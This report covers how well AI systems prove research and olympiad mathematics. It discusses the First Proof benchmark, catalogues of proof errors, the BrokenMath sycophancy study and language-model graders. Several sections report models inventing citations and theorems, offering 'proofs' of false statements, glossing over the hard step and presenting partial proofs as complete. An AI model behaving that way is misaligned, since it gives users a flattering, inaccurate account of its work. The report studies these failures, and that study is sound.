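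When some referees asked where the boundaries lay, the editors gave them a test for solutions with a mathematical error or gap. A solution needed minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without anyone checking the fix, and major revisions otherwise. The olympiad proof that omitted the digit count would need only minor revisions, since any specialist would add the missing inequality correctly.

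The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

A solution can therefore pass without being a complete proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the individual referees' recommendations. In 9 of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee flagged a mathematical error or gap. Some of these flags may have been overcautious. For example, one step that a referee found unclear follows directly from a textbook formula.

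One passing solution, ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3, didn't fully answer the question. The problem considers a weighted average of independent yes-or-no events, each with probability p, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. It asks for which values of p the average has probability at least p of being at least p, whatever the weights. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the claim for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. That leaves most values below 1/3 open. The contributors' own solution is also incomplete, proving the claim only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. All three referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new, and recommended minor revisions.

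### How the editors settled a split panel

Referees disagreed about ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, which concerns matroids, structures that abstract linear independence. A matroid has parts called flats, and one flat can lie inside another as a line lies inside a plane. Suppose a rule swaps flats so that containment reverses, and applying it twice restores the original arrangement. In ordinary space, taking perpendiculars does this by swapping lines through the origin with planes through the origin. The problem asks whether the rule extends to a larger family of objects built from the matroid, called tropical linear subspaces.

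It does. The contributors, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, thought a good system had a 60–70% chance of realising this and constructing the extended rule, but only a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that the rule always produces objects of the right kind.

ProofCouncil's solution failed on a point of that sort. The argument depended on one of its equations describing a particular kind of nested structure, which was presented as a known fact with two citations. One of the cited works proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees concluded that the fact isn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but came up with only some ideas and agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

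That ruled out minor revisions. Two referees recommended major revisions and the third recommended rejection. The editors chose rejection, noting in their summary that it wasn't clear in advance how to fill the gap. They gave major revisions to the UCLA solution to the same problem. It also had serious gaps, but the referees thought an expert might be able to complete the proof from its ideas. Neither solution passed, so the choice between the two verdicts didn't affect the scores.

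The referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass in only one case, the UCLA solution to Problem 7, which asks whether a certain geometric complex can always be shrunk to a point. Two referees recommended minor revisions and one recommended major revisions. They agreed that the solution was too badly written to publish, partly because it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Once they worked out what the word meant, they found the argument correct, so the solution passed with minor revisions.

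The referees agreed on whether to pass each of the other 38 solutions. Pairs of judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of proofs, but First Proof's referees judged less independently, because they met in person and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points. Several solutions were also easy to fail, including some that the systems that wrote them had labelled as partial.

### What the systems solved in June

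| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Two more received at least one verdict of major revisions, and Problem 4, in metric geometry, received only rejections.

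Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and describes the threshold for passing as somewhat murky. By the editors' published decisions, the score is six. A seventh would probably have been Problem 6, which ProofCouncil lost to server errors, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof of it on its own.

A harness did not guarantee a better score. The UCLA harness passed on as many problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 41 times the cost. Momus was at a disadvantage because its base model had already failed on all ten problems in the preliminary tests, and its developers reported technical faults that corrupted at least four calls to the model.

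The time mathematicians had spent on a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. The table covers the six problems whose contributors gave a usable estimate of the time needed.

| Problem | Time needed, according to the contributors | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at about a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
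| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, a differential equation with random noise | Four or five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four or five months, as part of work on a larger conjecture | 2 of 3 |

Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best when a problem resembled one in the literature. The clearest case is Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz. He had recently proved a conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, after about four years of intermittent work, and Problem 2 is a variant that his published theorem doesn't cover. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his argument.

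Problem 5 is the best counterexample. The task was to determine whether a certain equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, using a different approach from the contributors' and proving a somewhat stronger result along the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

### Three scores and a penalty

In the third batch, in October, contributors' proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. In June, a verdict of minor revisions could mean that a proof had a small mathematical error, or that it was correct but failed to credit earlier work. The October reviewers therefore gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether the proof credits the work it relies on). According to Jiang and colleagues, the correctness scale ran from −1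 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models behind them.

| System | Models | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
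| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, which is another reason not to assume that a harness improves results.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. First Proof (2026) tested it in the Humanize harness and reports that every solution had major errors. Reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models are more than ten months behind the leading models in research mathematics, compared with about four months on general benchmarks. But the test covered only one open-weight model in one harness, and the harness may have caused some of the weakness. In January 2027, the organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately to find out how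 they fail.

### What the penalty for wrong answers changed

In June, a wrong proof counted the same as no proof, so a system had nothing to lose by submitting one. In October, a declined problem scored 0 and a wrong proof could score as low as −1. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and a system's proof has probability p of being correct. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

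which is positive only if p is greater than 1/2. To get the best total, the system should submit a proof only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Siege was the system that used this option. It declined five problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten right, so there is no sign that Siege's submissions were more reliable, although five problems are too few to be sure. GPT-6 Astra missed only three problems, so it must have solved at least two of the five that Siege declined. Siege had not taken part in June, and it's unclear how many problems it would have declined without the penalty.

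The penalty affects a system's total score but not the number of problems it solves, which is the figure most people will quote. For example, two systems might each prove five out of ten results correctly. If one submits wrong proofs for the remaining five and the other declines them, their totals are 0 and 5, but both have solved five problems. A developer who cares only about that count should still have the system answer everything.

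A mathematician using the systems would much prefer the second one, because somebody has to read each wrong proof to find out that it's wrong. Negative marking also gives some credit for honesty. In June, ProofCouncil made clear that its answer to Problem 4 was only partial, but the editors rejected it, just as they rejected ChatGPT's answer, which relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. Under the October rules, ProofCouncil could have declined and scored 0. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test similarly gives a model points for admitting that it has no proof.

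### Costs, writing and citations

Running ProofCouncil on the October problems cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra cost $36. Both runs cost less than their June counterparts. ProofCouncil solved only two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, so each extra problem cost about $926. ProofCouncil's most expensive answer in June, a $951 attempt at Problem 4, was rejected. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that he worried about grant proposals with large budgets for buying computation from technology companies.

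Attribution was poor in June. Two of the three passing solutions to Problem 2 didn't cite Schwartz's paper, even though they used his labels B, T, D and H. One of the two cited older work on the same subject, and a referee called it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited too. The third cited the paper, but only as background for the other half of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that some of these solutions would count as plagiarism if a person had submitted them. All three passed anyway, because poor attribution could not lower a correct solution's rating below minor revisions.

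First Proof reports that the leading models' citations had improved substantially by October. But reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

Citations matter for checking a proof as well as for giving credit. In its June answer to a problem in algebraic combinatorics, ProofCouncil listed the right papers at the end but didn't cite them in the text, where it called some of their results "standard". The referees said this made the solution harder to check.

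Exposition remained weak in October. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had negative average scores for it. Only one of the ten failed on correctness, so at least two correct proofs must have been badly written.

In the June reports, referees complained of missing diagrams, undefined terms and painstaking treatment of trivial steps, often alongside thin arguments for the hard ones. One proof included the explanation "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 6 correct and complete, but a reviewer described it as having its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". However, the reviewers thought ChatGPT's proof of Problem 1 was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution.

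### What ten problems can show

Ten problems are enough to distinguish a system that solves nine from one that solves none, but not from one that solves seven. On the October problems, ProofCouncil solved three that GPT-6 Astra missed, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. If the two were equally good, chance would split those four problems at least that unevenly about five times in eight.

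The improvement since June is also uncertain. OpenAI's model went from five problems to seven, but the problems and the scoring were different. The proofs could also be longer, which may have made the second set harder.

Every First Proof problem has a known proof of at most 5, 8 or 12 pages, depending on the batch, so the test leaves out results that need a long chain of new theory. As in an olympiad, a system also benefits because a short proof exists. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

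First Proof resembles research more than an olympiad does in that six of the ten June problems did not state the conclusion. A system had to work out what was true before it could prove it. Momus chose the wrong answer to two of these six and tried to prove false statements.

**Problems that earlier models failed.** Preliminary testing could make the problems harder than a typical sample of research questions. The effect was probably small in June. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, recalls about 20 questions early on, and the organisers dropped only two after the preliminary tests, both because the answer followed quickly from published work. Still, the contributors chose which questions to offer, and the organisers wanted ones that needed an unusual insight. A score of seven out of ten therefore doesn't mean that a system can settle 70% of research questions.

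*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids hand-picking problems by using randomly sampled conjectures. It also describes Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. The set is ten times the size of a First Proof batch, but each question has a single definite answer, so it can be used as a final-answer benchmark. Johannes Schmitt and others introduced another research-level benchmark, IMProofBench, in 2025. Schmitt is also on the team that built the ProofCouncil harness, which some accounts call IMProofBench, but ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten is from First Proof.

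First Proof's referees had two days, while journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof, according to Scientific American. One referee who found no mathematical errors in UCLA's solution to Problem 6 still called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 was rejected because it slightly overstated what a cited result proves, an error the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating. A solution with such an error would pass if every referee missed it. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the solutions and referee reports are public, so other mathematicians can look for missed errors.

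Because the solutions are published, each batch can test systems on unseen problems only once. In September, three months after the solutions appeared, Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness on the June problems with web access switched off. The harness recorded full solutions to nine of the ten, compared with six passes for the best system in June. But a language model decided which of the new proofs to accept, and no panel of specialists has reviewed them.

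## Catalogues of errors in generated proofs

Two systems with the same score can fail in very different ways, so a score doesn't help someone checking a proof decide which parts to distrust. Three studies from the first half of 2025 sorted the errors in failed proofs into categories. The models they tested are now old, but the categories still fit most of what First Proof's referees found a year later.

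### Three classifications from 2025

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues asked their olympiad markers to label the first error in each of the 264 USAMO solutions. The markers had four labels:

- Logic: a fallacy or an unjustified leap.
- Assumption: an unproved or incorrect assumption on which later steps depend.
- Creativity: a strategy that could not have worked.
- Algebra or arithmetic: a miscalculation that affects the result.

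Logic errors were the most common. Models also treated crucial steps as trivial, and o3-mini often did so when the whole proof depended on the step. Most models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

Calculation errors were rare except in the original DeepSeek-R1. In one solution, it had to check whether the sum of the fourth powers of the binomial coefficients for n = 7 is divisible by 8. It calculated the sum as 1,894,391, which is not, and wrongly eliminated a case. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May made no critical miscalculations.

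Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, used 455 problems from the IMO shortlists, the pools from which each year's olympiad problems are chosen. Seven evaluators, who were former national olympiad medallists or who held or were studying for a relevant PhD, read solutions by o1, o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They could assign more than one of six labels to each failed solution. Fewer than 4% of any model's solutions were correct.

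"Inventing wrong facts" was the most common label for four of the five models and the second most common for the other. "Proposal without verification", where a model proposes a method or strategy without arguing that it works, came next overall. Models more often guessed by trial and error or generalised from a few examples when a problem had a definite final answer, and more often invented facts or left a proposal unverified when it asked only for a proof.

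Differences between the five models are harder to interpret because each model was probably given different problems. The published percentages fit about 104 solutions for DeepSeek-R1, 103 for o1 and 90 for o3-mini, so the evaluators probably divided the 455 problems among the models.

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ten models each tried 200 problems, ranging from junior high school to undergraduate mathematics. About 1,400 of the 2,000 proofs failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and assigned the labels, choosing as many as applied from ten categories and an "other" category. Four categories dominated for every model:

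- logic violation, a step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra
- hidden assumption, such as using a theorem without establishing its conditions
- vague argument, which relies on intuition or the word "obvious"
- incomplete proof, which leaves out an essential part

On harder problems, hidden assumptions made up a slightly smaller share of the errors and the other three a larger share.

People checked 240 of Gemini's pass-or-fail verdicts and mostly agreed with them, but they didn't check the labels Gemini gave the proofs. Gemini also tended to label a proof incomplete if it correctly used an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. Some of the "incomplete proofs" may therefore be complete, which would make that label's frequency too high.

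### Eight kinds of error

The table merges the categories into eight. Most of the examples are adapted from the two larger classifications.

| Error | Worked instance | Label used by Mahdavi and colleagues | Label used by Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inference | From a < b and c < d, conclude that a − c < b − d. But 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 would then give 1 < −3. | Calculation mistakes, if algebraic | Logic violation |
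| Unproved key claim | In a game, "Alice can always force Bob into a losing position", with no argument that her strategy does this. | Proposal without verification | Vague argument or incomplete proof |
| Generalising from small cases | 3²ⁿ − 1 is 8, 80 and 728 for n = 1, 2 and 3, so 8 always divides it. | Proof by example, or solution by trial and error | Over generalization |
| Circular argument | Assume √2 is irrational. Then it is not a fraction, so it is irrational. | Begging the question | Circular reasoning |
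| Missing case | Declare √x differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1 without checking 0, where it is not. | None | Wrong division or boundary neglect |
| Misapplied theorem | Differentiate a function known only to be continuous. The function \|x\| is continuous but has no derivative at 0. | None | Hidden assumption |
| Invented or unsupportive citation | By the "Harmonic Square Root Theorem", 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like 2√n. No such theorem exists, and the sum grows like ln n. | Inventing wrong facts | None |
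| Proving a different statement | To show that a series converges, show only that its terms tend to 0. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … do, but the series diverges. | None | Transformation error |

The four labels in *Proof or Bluff?* are too broad to match these rows. No row covers the paper's "creativity" errors either, because following a hopeless strategy is a failure to find a proof and needn't involve a false step.

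Many real errors fit more than one row. In one shortlist problem, n blocks each weigh at least 1 and have a total weight of 2n. The task is to prove that, for any r from 0 to 2n − 2, some of the blocks have a combined weight between r and r + 2. A model claimed that any two different totals are at least 1 apart. This is false for blocks of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, because the first two differ by only 0.5, and the evaluators labelled the claim an invented fact. The solution also contains a false inference, because the proof needs neighbouring totals to be at most 2 apart, and a minimum distance between totals wouldn't guarantee that even if the claim were true.

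Another shortlist problem concerns a polynomial P(x, y, z) that three substitutions leave unchanged. The task is to prove that P can be written as a polynomial in t = x² + y² + z² − xyz. The model checked that the substitutions leave t unchanged, then asserted that P must depend only on t. The evaluators labelled this begging the question. However, the model's check proves that the substitutions leave every polynomial in t unchanged. This is the converse of what the problem asks, so the label "proving a different statement" fits at least as well.

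Adding up the error frequencies from the three studies would be a mistake. One counted only the first error in each solution, while the others counted every kind of error present. People labelled the errors in two of the studies, and a model labelled them in the third. The studies also used different problems and models.

### The hardest step in newer proofs

The strongest models now make few outright errors on olympiad problems. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, a secondhand account of MathArena's results, describes only one significant failure by GPT-5.4, which tried to disprove the statement in Problem 5 with an invalid counterexample. A single such attempt, if graded zero, would account for seven of the eight points GPT-5.4 lost.

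Generated proofs still often fail on research problems. In First Proof's June batch, Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that solutions often handled the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited a paper that didn't contain the result.

In its answer to Problem 3, about weighted averages of yes-or-no events, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced the cases with p up to 1/3 to two lemmas. The reduction was straightforward and appeared correct, but all the difficulty was in the lemmas. ChatGPT credited both to published work, but the referees found neither in the sources it cited. The first lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. The UCLA harness also credited two similar lemmas to the literature, and the referees found a counterexample to the first.

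The editors' summaries describe at least seven of the 22 failed solutions in this way, including all five by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro:

| Problem | What ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did at the decisive step |
|---|---|
| 3, discrete probability | Credited two lemmas to sources that don't contain them |
| 4, metric geometry | Quoted a theorem, essentially the statement to be proved, from a paper that doesn't contain it |
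| 5, an equation with random noise | Cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere |
| 8, matroids | Appealed to "standard arguments" in one vague paragraph, with citations to important but irrelevant works |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it |

The disputed property appears in the solution to Problem 5 as the "key point". A referee with little time could reasonably start by checking the step described as standard in a proof.

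Earlier models also gave hard steps too little justification. Mahdavi and colleagues had already found vague claims introduced by "It is easy to show that", and o3-mini was labelling crucial steps trivial in the same period. Stronger systems now get more of the surrounding argument right, which makes the bad step harder to find. The problems given to models have also changed. Research papers routinely build on published theorems, so a research problem gives a model more opportunity to offer a citation in place of an argument.

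Weaker systems also still make older kinds of error. The Momus harness began its answer to Problem 4 with two false inequalities about four-dimensional rectangles. Making every edge c times longer multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. On Problem 2, Momus relied on Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands, which does not apply because the maps in this problem stretch the surface. On Problem 10, it made up a definition of the property it had to prove and supported the definition with a paper written before anyone had defined the property in that generality.

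The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 4 proved a theorem that was weaker than the one requested and followed from standard facts.

### Requests to prove false statements

In *BrokenMath*, a test built on altered competition problems, Petrov and colleagues call it sycophancy when a model accepts a user's false statement and supplies a proof.

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini more than 600 problems with their solutions and asked it for a false version of each that would look plausible to someone who hadn't seen the original. An IMO medallist then refined the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too easy to spot. This left 504 false statements, 183 from problems with a final answer and 321 from problems that asked for a proof.

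Three kinds of change were common. Some versions require a proof of a wrong answer. Others require an object that doesn't exist. For example, one original problem is to find all functions satisfying a certain equation. The only solution is the function that is always zero, but the altered problem is to prove that a nonzero solution exists. A third group reverses a property, for instance by describing a losing position in a game as a winning one.

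The researchers sorted the responses into four classes:

- Ideal: disproves the false statement and recovers the original theorem.
- Corrected: recovers the original theorem without disproving the false one.
- Detected: identifies the statement as false but doesn't recover the original.
- Sycophant: offers a proof of the false statement.

GPT-5 mini did the sorting, by majority vote over three runs, and agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 responses.

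The table gives the percentage of false statements for which a model offered a proof. The last two columns split the proof problems by whether the model had solved the original version.

| Model | All problems | Proof problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 38.9 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.7 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5 | 49.5 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
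| Grok 4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 78.8 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

Among the ten models, those that solved more of the original problems tended to be less sycophantic, but there were exceptions. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.4% of the original problems, the third-best result, but also had the highest rate of false proofs.

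Proof problems are also harder on average than final-answer problems, which could explain part of the difference between the first two columns. When Petrov and colleagues compared sets of similar difficulty, most models still offered more false proofs on the proof problems, but Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models offered fewer.

In another experiment, the researchers edited the conversation to make the false theorem look like the model's own suggestion. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. This matters for systems that propose conjectures and then try to prove them.

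These figures are more than a year old and don't describe current models. The closest evidence for some later models is MathArena's BrokenArXiv. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7% on it, which implies that it claimed to prove at most about 28% of the false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%, which implies that it claimed to prove roughly 90% or more. BrokenArXiv uses different problems from *BrokenMath*, so these rates can't show whether models have improved since then.

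### Possible causes

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this explains the invented facts, because such a reward does not discourage false steps in a solution that reaches the correct answer.

Some errors show clear traces of this kind of training. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that the answer to a USAMO problem was all even numbers, but then boxed the number 2. Training had accustomed models to putting a final answer in a box, and QwQ decided that the problem required a boxed answer. In another case, a model had to find the largest number of knights that could always be kept apart in a labyrinth of n straight walls. It found 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three walls, and concluded that the answer is always n + 1. That is correct, so a reward based on the answer would have given full credit to a solution with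 no proof.

The evidence that rewarding final answers leads models to invent facts is weaker. Invented facts were more common on problems without a final answer, where a model has nothing to guess and must somehow connect the premises to the conclusion. This is consistent with the explanation but gives it little support. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would require training two versions of one model, rewarding answers in one and proofs in the other, and comparing their errors.

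Invented citations may have a separate cause. Petrov and colleagues found them in all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at the last USAMO problem. They suspect that Gemini had learned during training to look up sources, and made them up when it had no internet access. But lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because First Proof's harnesses could fetch papers and tried to check their citations, and false ones still got through.

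Training may also reward proofs for looking convincing. Petrov and colleagues cite research from outside mathematics in which human raters, and models trained on their ratings, favoured persuasive but untruthful responses. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem.

In one *BrokenMath* experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote four responses to each false statement and picked the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. This lowered its rate of false proofs by 8.6 points. The rate would have fallen much further if the model had picked a response that didn't "prove" the false statement whenever it had written one, but it often picked a false proof instead. If a judge like this supplied the reward during training, it would reinforce convincing false proofs.

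However, a model may skimp on the hard step of a proof even if it was never rewarded for being persuasive. If it can do only the easy parts, it will naturally write more about them. Guo and colleagues tested this by telling three models to avoid vague arguments and to prove any nontrivial theorem they used. The share of correct proofs rose from 24.5% to 28% for Doubao, a ByteDance model, but fell from 21% to 20.5% for o4-mini and from 37% to 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1. If the gaps had mostly been a matter of style, this instruction should have closed many of them. It seems more likely that the models couldn't supply the missing arguments.

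**Unacknowledged failure.** Models rarely state that they have no proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, the only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at the second problem. By June 2026, admissions were more common. Five of First Proof's 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were partial, although one of these then continued as if it were complete.

None of those five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Its prompt, which OpenAI supplied, included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". That may have made it less likely to report failure, but the other systems also used different software, and one used a different main model, so the prompt may not be the cause.

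*BrokenMath* gives firmer evidence that instructions matter. When the researchers told models to check a statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell from 70.2% to about 36%. The model could evidently recognise many of the false statements but often didn't when asked only for a proof. The improvement came mainly from "corrected" responses, in which a model solved the intended problem without telling the user about the mistake. Additional training on good responses helped much less, lowering a small Qwen model's rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

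There is little sign that models conceal flaws they can detect in their proofs. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write 16 responses to each statement and give a confidence figure for each response. Choosing the response with the highest or lowest confidence made little difference, and the largest improvement was 6.4 points. A model with such uninformative confidence figures can't reliably follow an instruction to admit failure, because it often can't detect its failures.

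## Language models as graders, compared with experts and planted errors

An expert can need hours to check one long proof, and a language model can write hundreds of proofs in that time. Many researchers therefore ask another language model to grade the proofs. A model that misses a gap in its own proof may also miss it in someone else's, so researchers need to know how far to trust the grader. They compare its grades with experts' grades, or plant errors in correct proofs and see whether the grader catches them.

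### What a grader receives and returns

A model grader always receives the problem and the proof, and may also receive a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. Without either, it has to work out for itself whether the argument could succeed, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. It returns a score from 0 to 7, a label such as "partial", or a pass or fail, usually with a list of the errors it found.

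Here are invented scores for five proofs. A score of 6 or 7 is a pass.

| Proof | Expert's score | Grader's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Researchers summarise such scores in several ways:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs. Here it is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6 points.
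- Bias is the average difference with signs included, (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 − 1)/5 = +0.2. A positive bias means that the grader is too generous.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that the grader passes. The expert failed C, D and E, and the grader passed C and D, so the rate is 2/3.
- Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

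To calculate kappa, divide the average squared difference between the real pairs by the average over every possible pairing of an expert score with a grader score, and subtract the result from 1. The real pairs average 3/5 = 0.6. The 25 possible pairings average 10.6, so

kappa = 1 − 0.6/10.6 ≈ 0.94.

This grader passed two of the three wrong proofs, even though a mean absolute error of 0.6 and a kappa of 0.94 would be outstanding results. Neither measure depends on the pass mark. If the grader had given C and D a 4 instead of a 6, both values would have been the same, but it would have passed no wrong proofs.

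### ProofGrader and the value of a marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset built to find out what makes a good grader. It contains 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Gemini drafted a marking scheme for each problem. Five experts used these schemes as guides when scoring the proofs, but also gave credit for other valid approaches. When more than one expert marked a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

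The researchers then had language models mark the same proofs with different inputs. The table gives the mean absolute error for five of them, with the bias in brackets.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
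| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

The marking scheme helped most. A reference solution helped less, and using one alongside the scheme reduced only o3's error. Without either, every grader scored proofs too high, especially bad ones. For example, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that deserved 0 to 2.

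When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated marking scheme, its scores moved further from the experts'. Some of the agreement between o3 and the experts therefore comes from using the same marking scheme.

ProofGrader, the researchers' best grader, runs o3 five times with both inputs and takes the median score. Its mean absolute error is 0.926 points out of 7, compared with an average of 0.981 for a single run. In 77.7% of cases its score is within a point of the experts' score, which is about ten percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. When it over-marks, it often gives a proof credit for following the layout of the marking scheme or using sophisticated methods, even though a central claim is false. It also under-marks some proofs, for example by deducting points twice for one flaw.

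Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could pick the best of 16 attempts. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all 464. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, while the best proofs for each problem averaged 4.62. A grader that could only label proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, because it had no way to choose among the proofs it labelled correct. ProofGrader is useful for choosing between attempts, but an average of 4.14 means that many of the chosen proofs were still wrong. It also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, o3 chose much worse proofs.

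### Good averages and unreliable single marks

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs by 14 public models, giving it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Its average scores for the models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones.

They also built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-marked proofs for testing graders on single proofs. The grader must label each proof correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The four classes are about equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.3% right, and the best grader, o3, got 54.0%.

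The missing reference material explains part of the contrast, and averaging explains much of the rest. If a grader's random error on one proof is typically 2 points, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. Adding a point to every model's average would also leave the grader's correlation with the experts unchanged. A grader with these errors can rank models well, but its mark on any single proof may be badly wrong. Luong and colleagues used human experts for their main results.

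### Panels of cheap graders

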